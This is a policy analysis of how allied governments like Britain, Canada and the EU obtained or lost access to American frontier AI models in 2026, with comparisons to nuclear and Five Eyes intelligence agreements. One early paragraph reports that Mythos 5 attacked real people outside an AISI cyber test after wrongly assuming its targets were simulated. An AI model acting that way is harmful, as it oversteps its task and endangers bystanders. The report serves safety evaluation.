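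Allies did not immediately get Mythos 5 back for defensive work. Anthropic had restored it only to "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad. At the start of July, BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban* could not yet confirm whether Canadian organisations had it. The US had lifted the licence requirement, but access to the more capable model still depended on talks between Anthropic and the White House.

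British testers did have access to Mythos 5 that month. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found similar problems in other companies' models. An allied tester thus produced safety evidence that was also useful to Americans, and one drawback of excluding such testers is losing evidence of this kind.

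### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved partners, but it did not give the model to AISI beforehand. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access.

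At first this looked like a company's decision, and Kelly described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The office's director, Sean Cairncross, had joined the June talks with Anthropic over the export ban, according to teiss, a British security news site.

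In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official gave Politico two reasons for the policy. The government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and it thought it should go first "because they're American companies". The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier releases. AISI had worked on Fable's safeguards before the June launch, and Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model it had not tested before release. The United States may always have wanted to begin first, but until September that preference had not prevented AISI from testing models before release.

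The security reason is also weaker for testing than for operational use. AISI's examiners might find a flaw that American agencies had not yet fixed, but the government could have asked them to report it to Washington and keep it confidential.

It is also unclear how much the request influenced Anthropic's decision. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed so far, but Anthropic declined to comment, and the date of the request is not public. When it announced Mythos 5.1, the company said the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the government to add international partners. Its position was much the same in July, so it may have been following an arrangement left over from the export ban.

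Britain responded cautiously in public. An official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, had met Trump at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' summary in the Straits Times. The evidence for the reversal is this newspaper report, and no decision has been published.

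The reversal also only allowed companies to share their models, without requiring them to. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and it has not been confirmed whether AISI tested them beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses an assessment of Mythos 5.2's capabilities by METR, an independent American evaluator, but that doesn't show that the British institute had access too.

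### The legal order and the private request

The directive cut off access within hours, but it caused so much disruption that the government had a strong reason to end it quickly. Both American and foreign companies lost access to the models, and more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the curbs deprived defenders of their strongest tools, DW reported. Fable became available again after 19 days.

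A request is more precise, because officials can ask a company to leave out one institute in one country without American customers noticing. If they ask before the release, nobody loses a tool they already use. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for nearly six weeks before the reported reversal, about twice as long as Fable was offline, but comparatively few people outside government had reason to complain.

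Requests work better when the company knows that an order may follow. In June, Anthropic turned down a request to pause its release, and the government responded with export controls. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was answering a question about developers that might not come forward voluntarily (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had a clear warning before they received the September request. Their cooperation is hard to treat as a free choice, although no official is known to have threatened them over AISI.

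Neither method was transparent, but the order left more evidence. An "is informed" letter is confidential, so the public might have learned little if Anthropic had not announced it that night. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, which gave members of Congress a document to question. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members called the action a significant new application of export controls. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

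The September request has no published text. The public learned of it from anonymous officials more than three weeks after the release of the model it seems to have affected. RUSI contrasts this style of government with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that sets out when officials can demand information about a model or evaluate it.

The order was also easier to challenge. Anthropic could apply for licences or go to court, and customers could sue. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after the government restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether remote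 use is an export, so the government can claim again that it is.

A request would be much harder to challenge in court, because a company that follows one has formally made its own decision and there is no order for a court to cancel. If Anthropic had wanted to include AISI, it could have refused the request, but it had just spent most of June finding out how the government might respond.

Allied governments had no formal appeal against either measure. They could lobby, but their success depended on the administration's mood and its negotiations with Anthropic. "It's all about working things through with Dario," a White House official told the New York Post, referring to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an interview Axios (2026) published on 19 June, Trump was asked whether Anthropic or Amodei was a national security threat, and he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."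 He had met Amodei at the G7 and found him "nice" and "smart". Britain and Canada got Fable back because that relationship improved, though they had little influence over the relationship.

### What a binding promise might have changed

Britain and Canada both had discretionary access. Canada's came from a company programme and that of Britain's AISI from voluntary cooperation, so neither government could accuse Washington of breaking a promise. Their experience is strong evidence that a close alliance does not make such access secure, but much weaker evidence of how Washington would behave if it had given a binding guarantee.

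The directive would have overridden any contract with Anthropic, so only a guarantee from the United States government would have been useful to an ally. Officials would then have had to exempt the ally or openly break an agreement, and they might have tried harder to find a way to exempt it.

The letter of 26 June suggests that the Commerce Department could have made an exception for an allied agency. Within two weeks of the ban, it had approved more than 100 organisations by name, and it could have added the Canadian cyber security centre to the list without working out how to check every user's nationality. Starmer's broader request to give British people and companies access was harder to grant. A treaty right for one or two named agencies would be easier to honour in an emergency than a right for a whole country.

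Even so, a treaty might fail when an ally needed it. The official reason for both restrictions was security, and governments often reserve the right to set aside their promises for that reason. Geist wants Canada to use its trade negotiations with the United States to seek legal assurances that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion based on nationality. But the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets each country take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. If the same exception covered a new promise on AI, Lutnick's successor could send the same letter. To prevent that, Canada would have to persuade Washington to narrow the exception for AI models, or at least to give notice and accept an outside review before using it.

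## How allied governments obtain access

No allied government is known to hold a treaty right to an American frontier model. The allies that had access in 2026 got it by signing agreements with companies or joining company-run programmes. Allies could also secure a commitment from the US government or trade something that American developers need for access, but both routes are largely untried.

### Britain's agreements with developers

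In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country "early or priority access" to their models. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, limited the pledge to research and safety, so it covered testing but not, for example, use by British intelligence analysts. He gave no deadline. The word "or" also allowed a company to give British examiners priority on the day of release without giving them access any earlier.

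The policy researchers Mulani and Whittlestone wrote that week, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, that nobody had yet put the pledge into operation. They also doubted that access to a finished model would give ministers enough warning. They wanted companies to report on their largest models before training, during training and before release, and to include their own test results and the computing power they used. Ideally, one report would arrive at least a month before training began. Under the pledge alone, a company could comply and Britain might still not hear of a model until it was nearly ready for sale.

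The promise grew a little firmer in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the institute that became AISI. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament welcomed commitments from companies to let the institute test their models before deployment. But according to the chair's record of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments took responsibility mainly for models developed in their own countries. They would work with like-minded governments "as appropriate" and share results with countries where a model was going on sale, if they could do so safely. The European Union, Japan and South Korea took part and could expect to hear about some test results, but nobody promised them access to the models. An American official arguing in 2026 that Washington should test American models first could have cited that text for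 some support.

Britain then signed a separate memorandum with each of the three developers in 2025:

- In February, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to continue Anthropic's research collaboration with AISI. They did not mention access to models.
- In July, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), they agreed that their work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.
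- In December, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts for 36 months.

All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Britain also gave up an obvious way to enforce the last one by agreeing that taking part would neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for government contracts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its staff and offices there are subject to British law. But the British minister made the agreement with Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, which is subject to American law.

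The wording of the memorandums is a poor guide to the access the AI Security Institute (AISI) received. AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that the public could not see, although their memorandums promise the least. Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026, similar to its agreement with CAISI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Companies have a practical reason to cooperate, because AISI's examiners find flaws that developers want to fix before criminals discover them. That reason can sustain a voluntary arrangement for years, but it does little to protect AISI's access when the home government objects, as AISI found when it did not receive Mythos 5.1.

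### Programmes that companies run

Allies need operational access to defend their networks, and until now this access has mostly come from companies' own programmes. One of these is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join them.

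Anthropic chose the newcomers based on how much damage an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many maintain software that other organisations depend on, and others run power, water, health or communications systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company had discussed the expansion with the US government but announced the decision as its own.

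Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the Financial Times' list of countries, which includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. Most participants were companies or non-profit organisations, so the government of a listed country could not necessarily use Mythos. It might benefit only because its software supplier had found and repaired a flaw. Canada was in a stronger position because its cyber security centre took part.

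OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions on security work. In the spring of 2026 the company began briefing the other Five Eyes governments so that they could pass the vetting and sign up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. American agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Governments that get access this way are customers, and OpenAI can change the policy their access depends on.

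The European Union dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to its newest cyber model. The Commission had not yet decided which body should receive it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* named the cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office and the department for digital policy as candidates. ENISA could use the model to help defend European networks, whereas the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, would be more interested in whether the model complied with the law.

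Anthropic had not agreed to share Mythos, and it turned down a meeting with European legislators and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would ensure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

The AI Act lets European Union officials evaluate a model to enforce the law, which amounts to testing access. No other ally had a comparable power, but it would have met only part of the Union's needs. The Act does not entitle ENISA to spend a year scanning hospital networks with Mythos. It also covers only models on the European market, so a developer could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe.

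Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The June directive came less than two weeks later. On 1 July, just after the ban was lifted, Regnier said the Union was still seeking Mythos but meanwhile had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

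The AI Office had gained its powers a month earlier, but there is no good evidence that Regnier's threat secured access. Anthropic had made its offer before the Office had those powers, and the ban and subsequent talks with Washington explain the delay at least as well. It is also unclear how much ENISA can do with the model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes the agency as testing Mythos, although Glasswing partners normally use it on their own software. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

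### The August promise of "timely access"

The closest thing to a commitment between governments came from the Five Country Ministerial, a meeting of the Five Eyes countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers, held in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), the ministers committed to deepen collaboration with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security".

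The commitment is to collaborate with industry, and access is one example of what that might involve. The United States does not promise the other four anything. "Enabling" access is also less than providing it, since an American official could claim to have enabled access by declining to block a sale.

The ministers also did not specify who would receive the access. The aim of strengthening cyber security suggests government defenders, but "secure innovation" sounds more like businesses, and a commercial subscription for a bank in Sydney could fit their wording. This ambiguity also makes it hard to tell whether they meant testing or operational access. Cyber defence requires operational access, but elsewhere in the passage they discussed which model features might call for more government scrutiny, and scrutiny requires testing.

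The ministers set no date for "timely" access. It could mean access during a model's internal stage, at the same time as American agencies, or soon enough to be useful. An ally that received a model after the American government's 30-day window would struggle to prove that the access was late. The ministers also left "frontier models" undefined, and their discussion of which characteristics deserved scrutiny suggests that they had not settled on a list.

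The communiqué contains no deadline, no complaints procedure and no consequence for a government that does nothing. The UK government published its version, *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), as a policy paper, not a treaty. The ministers who agreed the text were also not in a position to guarantee it, because in the United States the Commerce Department controls exports and the request to withhold models from AISI came from a White House office.

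Six days after the meeting ended, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Britain could not call this a breach of the communiqué, which does not mention testing by AISI. The companies' November 2023 commitments to allow testing before deployment were more relevant, but Britain could not legally enforce them. The communiqué's sentence about timely access may still help allied diplomats. When they ask for more specific terms, they can quote words the administration has already agreed to. To become a guarantee, the sentence would need to name the agencies, models, permitted uses and a date, and an American official with authority over exports would have to sign it.

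### Data centres in return for access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks allies should offer AI developers computing power, which they are short of. Developers need enormous amounts of it for inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast, he proposed that allies host data centres for the leading developers and ask in return for guaranteed access at parity with the US commercial market. Under such a deal, if Anthropic sold Fable to American companies, it would have to sell it in the host country as well.

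An ally's main attraction would be speed. Leicht puts the benchmark for building a large data centre at 18 to 24 months. He thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Companies might also want to reduce their exposure to American politics, including local opposition to data centres. He knew of no agreement that already guaranteed access in this way. The United Arab Emirates had struggled even to get permission to import the chips, and a project in Norway included an early form of the idea but predated the urgent worry about access.

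Leicht would have allied governments negotiate with AI companies instead of with Washington. Britain and the United States had signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that included data centres, but by his account American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. A government that grants access can threaten to remove it over an unrelated dispute. But companies can also pull back, as OpenAI did from its part of the British plan, citing energy prices and copyright. A host country would therefore need a contract with penalties, not just a developer's announcement.

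The arrangement would give the developer a reason to defend its foreign customers. If officials proposed a ban on foreign use, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia could tell them that the ban would break contracts and endanger computing capacity that American companies relied on. Leicht thinks a small incentive is often enough for someone in the discussions to argue for exempting allies.

He regards the Fable ban as a poor test of the idea, because Anthropic switched the model off for Americans too, so parity survived. He also expects Washington will rarely have strong security reasons to withhold from allies a product that any American company can buy. The June directive is a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledges. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. With reliable nationality checks, the company might have had to cut off foreign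 users while still serving Americans, which the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

Hosting a model abroad may also strengthen Washington's legal position. To run a model in a British data centre, the developer has to send the weights there, which looks much more like an export than using an American server remotely does. In a dispute, the host country could cut off the data centre's electricity, but it could not run the model unless the developer gave it a usable copy. Cutting the power would also end the host's own service if that data centre supplied it.

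Canada's cyber security centre could not have got Mythos through commercial parity, because Mythos was never on the open market. Leicht accepts that allies would find it harder to use data centres to win access to restricted models, or to whatever American agencies use. Allied agencies and companies would have to meet security standards, probably set in Washington, covering their networks, general security and links to China. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the Fable restrictions were partly a response to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had Chinese ties.

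Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, distinguishes three dangers for countries that buy AI from abroad, and recommends a different protection against each.

- **Higher prices or worse service.** A country can avoid dependence on one supplier by building software that works with several models.
- **Reduced supply.** A developer might need its chips for training or for customers at home. An importer cannot stockpile AI as it can oil, so it should spread its purchases across data centres in several places and perhaps build some of its own.
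- **A complete cut-off.** No contract removes this danger. A government can keep secure data centres for its most important work and support a weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared reserve.

The reserve would keep public services running, but it would be less useful against attackers with a better model. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own competitive frontier model. That price is a major reason to keep bargaining with American suppliers.

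### Bargaining power in the chip supply chain

Besides land and electricity, some allies have chip industry suppliers that American developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies produce much of the memory that AI processors need, and Japanese suppliers provide essential chemicals and equipment. Leicht sees such bottlenecks as a long-term asset for a country that does not build frontier models, because they create at least some mutual dependence.

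The United States has been organising these suppliers through Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the European Union and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Axios did not report any promise of access in return. If there was none, they gave Washington part of what it wanted without using their best opportunity to ask for access.

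European governments may have another chance to negotiate access. In July a European delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue that was expected to cover both frontier models and chip supply. Negotiating the two together would let the Dutch government, for instance, make further cooperation conditional on operational access for ENISA. Regnier said the Union's legislation was not up for negotiation, which rules out one possible concession.

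Allies can use their place in the supply chain more effectively to win a promise of access than to enforce it in an emergency. An American order can cut off a hosted model within hours, but if the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, existing chip factories would keep running and American developers might not notice a shortage for months. The ban would also hurt Dutch companies and chip buyers everywhere. American officials might reasonably doubt that an ally would impose one over a two-week interruption, though they might take the threat seriously if they planned to exclude Europe for years.

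| Route | Who promises what | Type of access | What supports the promise | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a company | Developers cooperate with AISI; Google DeepMind offers priority technical access | Testing | Reputation and the value of AISI's findings; no legal duty | The developer, Britain or Washington |
| Company programme | The developer admits organisations that pass its vetting | Mainly operational | The developer's own terms; in the EU, a separate legal power to evaluate models | The developer or Washington |
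| August communiqué | Five governments will work with industry to enable "timely access" | Undefined | Diplomatic pressure | Any of the five, simply by not acting |
| Data centres or chip supplies in exchange | Under Leicht's proposal, the developer sells the host the same models as American customers | Commercial use; government use needs a further agreement | A contract, the developer's lobbying and the ally's ability to withhold something | The developer, by breaking the contract, or Washington |

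An ally can use several routes at once, as the European Union did when it relied on OpenAI's cyber model while waiting for Anthropic's. This protects the ally if one company refuses access, but it offers less protection against the American government, which could have issued the same order to both companies.

### Which allies to include

The Five Eyes are the usual first group for access because their governments already exchange secrets. They have vetted staff, secure networks and rules about who may pass information to whom. An agency that uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw in widely used software needs to protect that discovery in the same way. The group is also small, and its ministers already meet to discuss AI.

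These are good reasons to trust the four allies with sensitive results, but they do not show that all four can make equal use of a model. In May 2026 Australia was still setting up its AI safety institute. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia had agreed to share expertise and testing methods with AISI. A Five Eyes testing arrangement might therefore depend heavily on the British at first, with the others learning from AISI's work before doing much of their own.

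The Five Eyes group also leaves out the allies with the most bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all provide parts of the chip supply chain that the United States cannot quickly replace. If they joined the negotiations, they could ask for firmer terms than Britain or New Zealand could obtain alone. Without access, they would have more reason to support alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

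Excluding allies would also weaken defence. A flaw in business software from Germany or a phone from South Korea can expose American users, and the engineers who maintain those products are usually the best people to fix them. Anthropic tried to choose partners by how much harm an attack could do, and this led it well beyond the Five Eyes. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists NATO, Samsung and SK among the intended recipients, citing unnamed sources.

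The European Union is particularly difficult because 27 governments have a claim on its institutions, and some have closer relations with China or Russia than others. Giving access only to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be much narrower than giving it to every member state, provided the terms limited what the agency could pass on. An agreement with Japan or South Korea could likewise name one cyber agency and leave out telecommunications companies whose foreign links worried Washington.

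Leicht's security standard suggests a way to choose recipients without relying on old intelligence partnerships. Any allied agency that met the standard could have access, so ENISA or a South Korean agency might qualify before an unprepared ministry in a Five Eyes country. Allies would need a say in the standard, or at least a right to see it and challenge a refusal. Otherwise Washington could raise the requirements whenever it wanted to keep someone out.

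## What nuclear and intelligence sharing show about promises between allies

In 1943 the United States promised to share nuclear technology with Britain, but it stopped sharing within three years. A second promise, made in 1958, still holds. The two governments have also exchanged intercepted communications since the Second World War under a separate agreement. No ally has a comparable American commitment on frontier models, so these agreements are some of the best evidence of how well one might hold up.

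### The Quebec Agreement

By 1943 British scientists had done important early work on an atomic bomb, but the factories that could produce one were American. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Quebec that August and agreed to pool the work. In the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or give information to a third country, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the project from Washington.

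The committee's members and their technical advisers were to share everything, and scientists working on the same part of the research were to share fully with each other. But the two governments would share information about the design and operation of large plants only by ad hoc arrangement, and only to finish the bomb as early as possible. Britain therefore had only weak rights to the engineering it would need to make its own bomb, despite its strong rights to scientific knowledge.

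The consent clause worked once, in July 1945, when Britain's representatives on the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. We don't know what would have happened if they had refused.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, that full nuclear collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

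In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another memorandum, which called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help in building reactors to make plutonium. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant more. His officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Talks in the joint committee broke down in the spring of 1946.

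### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

That August Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, also called the McMahon Act. Under the act, an American who disclosed secret data on weapons or plutonium production to help a foreign country could go to prison for 20 years. An international agreement could override these rules only if it was made after the act and the Senate or Congress had approved it. The Quebec Agreement met neither condition.

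McMahon had not known about the agreement. Churchill told the House of Commons in April 1954 that he had shown it to McMahon two years earlier, and that the senator had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954). Churchill was recalling a private conversation with a man who had since died, in an angry debate in which he blamed Attlee for losing the agreement. But he also quoted a public statement by McMahon that nobody had told his committee what the wartime agreements contained. Attlee answered that informing American senators had been the Truman administration's job.

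Churchill had been just as secretive at home. In March 1944 he rejected a proposal to tell more ministers about the project, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. In 1954 he accepted in the Commons that the War Cabinet might have known only that some agreement existed, and said the need for secrecy had ruled out ratification in either country (Hansard, 13 April 1954).

Publishing the agreement might have led Congress to write an exception for Britain. Britain might still not have received the plant designs, because Truman had refused to provide them before the act passed. The act then prohibited such sharing, and later presidents could not lift the prohibition on their own.

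Allies face a similar danger now. If the White House privately assured Britain of access to American models, members of Congress drafting AI bills could restrict foreign access without knowing they were breaking a promise.

### Britain's own bomb

British ministers disagreed about whether they could afford to continue alone. On 25 October 1946, according to a British Academy chronology, the chancellor and the trade minister objected to spending £30–40 million on a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them, insisting on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly authorised work on the weapon, without inviting the two objectors. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

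Britain would probably have built a bomb even without the American refusal, but the McMahon Act meant that it had to do so with little American help. The government historian Gill Bennett, in *What's the context?* (2022), cites Peter Hennessy's view that ministers had an "atomic bias" from the start. A British Academy study of their motives found almost no sign of the idea that a great nation should never put its ultimate trust in others. Ministers wanted influence in Washington and a seat at arms-control talks.

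Britain had some bargaining power because it controlled uranium that the United States needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in November 1947. Under the January 1948 agreement, it obtained most of the ore, and Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson conceded that the Americans shared less in practice than Britain wanted.

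The new agreement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over American use of the bomb. In 1954 Churchill told the Commons that Britain had "no means but friendly persuasion" for influencing American nuclear policy.

The Americans resumed negotiations because they wanted uranium, but their negotiators could offer only what Congress permitted. Allies that hope to trade chip-making equipment for access to models could face the same limit. No equivalent statute restricts frontier models yet, so the Netherlands or Japan might get more for its cooperation before Congress passes one than afterwards.

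### The promise that lasted

Congress relaxed the law in stages. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed officials to share some restricted data with other nations. In 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress made larger changes to the law in 1958, and the American and British governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July that year.

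Under the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959), the United States would let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor and sell it fuel for ten years. Each country would give the other secret information about weapons when it judged this necessary to improve the other's designs, but neither would transfer an actual weapon.

Under Article I, each side shares only if it determines that doing so will promote its own security and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk". The United States can therefore refuse a particular transfer without breaking the agreement. This makes the agreement a weaker guarantee than its long life suggests. It may also help explain why the agreement has lasted, since a president who can decline one request has less reason to abandon the whole arrangement.

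Congress had also taken part this time. Article I repeats a test that Congress wrote into American law, now *42 U.S.C. § 2164*. When the governments amended the agreement in 1959, the new text had to go before Congress for 60 days, according to Hansard (1959). The process was slow, but it meant that legislators could not later discover a commitment they had never seen.

Britain was also in a stronger position because it had a hydrogen bomb. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, said in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024) that the agreement was "premised upon the UK's status as an independent nuclear power". Once Britain had the bomb, keeping weapon designs from it did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and its scientists had knowledge to offer in return. Sputnik is another possible explanation,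 because it gave Washington a reason to want stronger allies. These changes came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

Neither Britain nor the United States can end the whole agreement alone. Either may withdraw from the article on exchanging information, but only at the end of a fixed term and with a year's notice. In 2024 the two governments removed the last expiry date, which applied to provisions on transfers of materials and equipment. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* records that they also confirmed they would settle disputes by consultation alone. Britain therefore still has no court or arbitrator to turn to if the United States refuses to cooperate. Some peers complained that Parliament would lose its regular opportunity to examine the arrangement.

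Lasting access kept Britain dependent on the United States. In 1960 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Skybolt, an air-launched missile, but the Kennedy administration cancelled the project in 1962 because of its cost and technical problems. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, then persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead. An ally with a right to one named AI model could face the same problem if the developer retired it, so its agreement should also cover successors.

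Britain still relies on American missiles. The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Adjusting to new realities* (2026) found no imminent threat to Britain's access to core military capabilities but called the country's present dependence "no longer tenable". Suzanne Doyle, a historian of nuclear relations, told the committee that the United States had used this dependence to influence British policy.

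### How the Five Eyes share intelligence

British and American codebreakers signed the UKUSA Agreement in March 1946, five months before Congress passed the McMahon Act. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade, and the arrangement became the core of the Five Eyes. It has proved less fragile than the Quebec Agreement, lasting 80 years even though it was secret, no legislature approved it, and either side could end it by giving notice.

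So secrecy from Congress can't fully explain why nuclear sharing failed. Congress never passed a comparable ban on sharing signals intelligence, and each partner relied on the others' listening stations and codebreakers every day, so Washington would lose intelligence too if it stopped sharing. After 1945, by contrast, Britain would have received most of the benefit of further nuclear exchange.

An ally that only receives a model is in a position like Britain's in 1946. AISI's test results give Britain more to offer, but those results did not get Britain early access to Mythos 5.1.

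Three rules govern much of the exchange:

- **Sharing is the default.** The 1946 agreement covered intercepted messages, methods of breaking codes and finished translations. A partner could exclude something only if it asked to do so and the other agreed, and both intended to keep exceptions to a minimum.
- **The originator controls onward release.** If the NSA gives its British counterpart a report, the British need American permission before showing it to Germany. The 1958 nuclear agreement contains a similar rule, with an exception if the supplier has already given the same information to the third country.
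- **Each country can reserve material for itself.** American officials mark some documents NOFORN, which bars their release to foreign nationals, including those from the Five Eyes. Britain has its own "UK Eyes Only" marking.

Governments have used intelligence as leverage even within the Five Eyes partnership. In 1985, after New Zealand barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons, the United States reduced the intelligence it provided, although New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. In 2025 the United States paused intelligence assistance to Ukraine, which had no comparable treaty or partnership. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said in March 2026 that Britain needed to do more to reduce its dependence on the United States, including for intelligence sharing.

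### The same rules applied to a model

| Rule | What it would mean for a frontier model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before use, from the Quebec Agreement | The United States and Britain would each need the other's approval to use the model against a third country's networks | Agencies run many secret operations, so ministers could approve only broad types of use |
| Sharing by default, from UKUSA | Named allied agencies would receive each new model unless both governments agreed on an exception | A company owns the model |
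| Originator control, from UKUSA and the 1958 agreement | Britain could not let another country use the model or copy its weights | The rule might also cover flaws that Britain finds with the model |
| Reserved material, from Five Eyes practice | The United States could keep versions trained on its secrets and the results of tests on its military networks | Officials might reserve the entire model |
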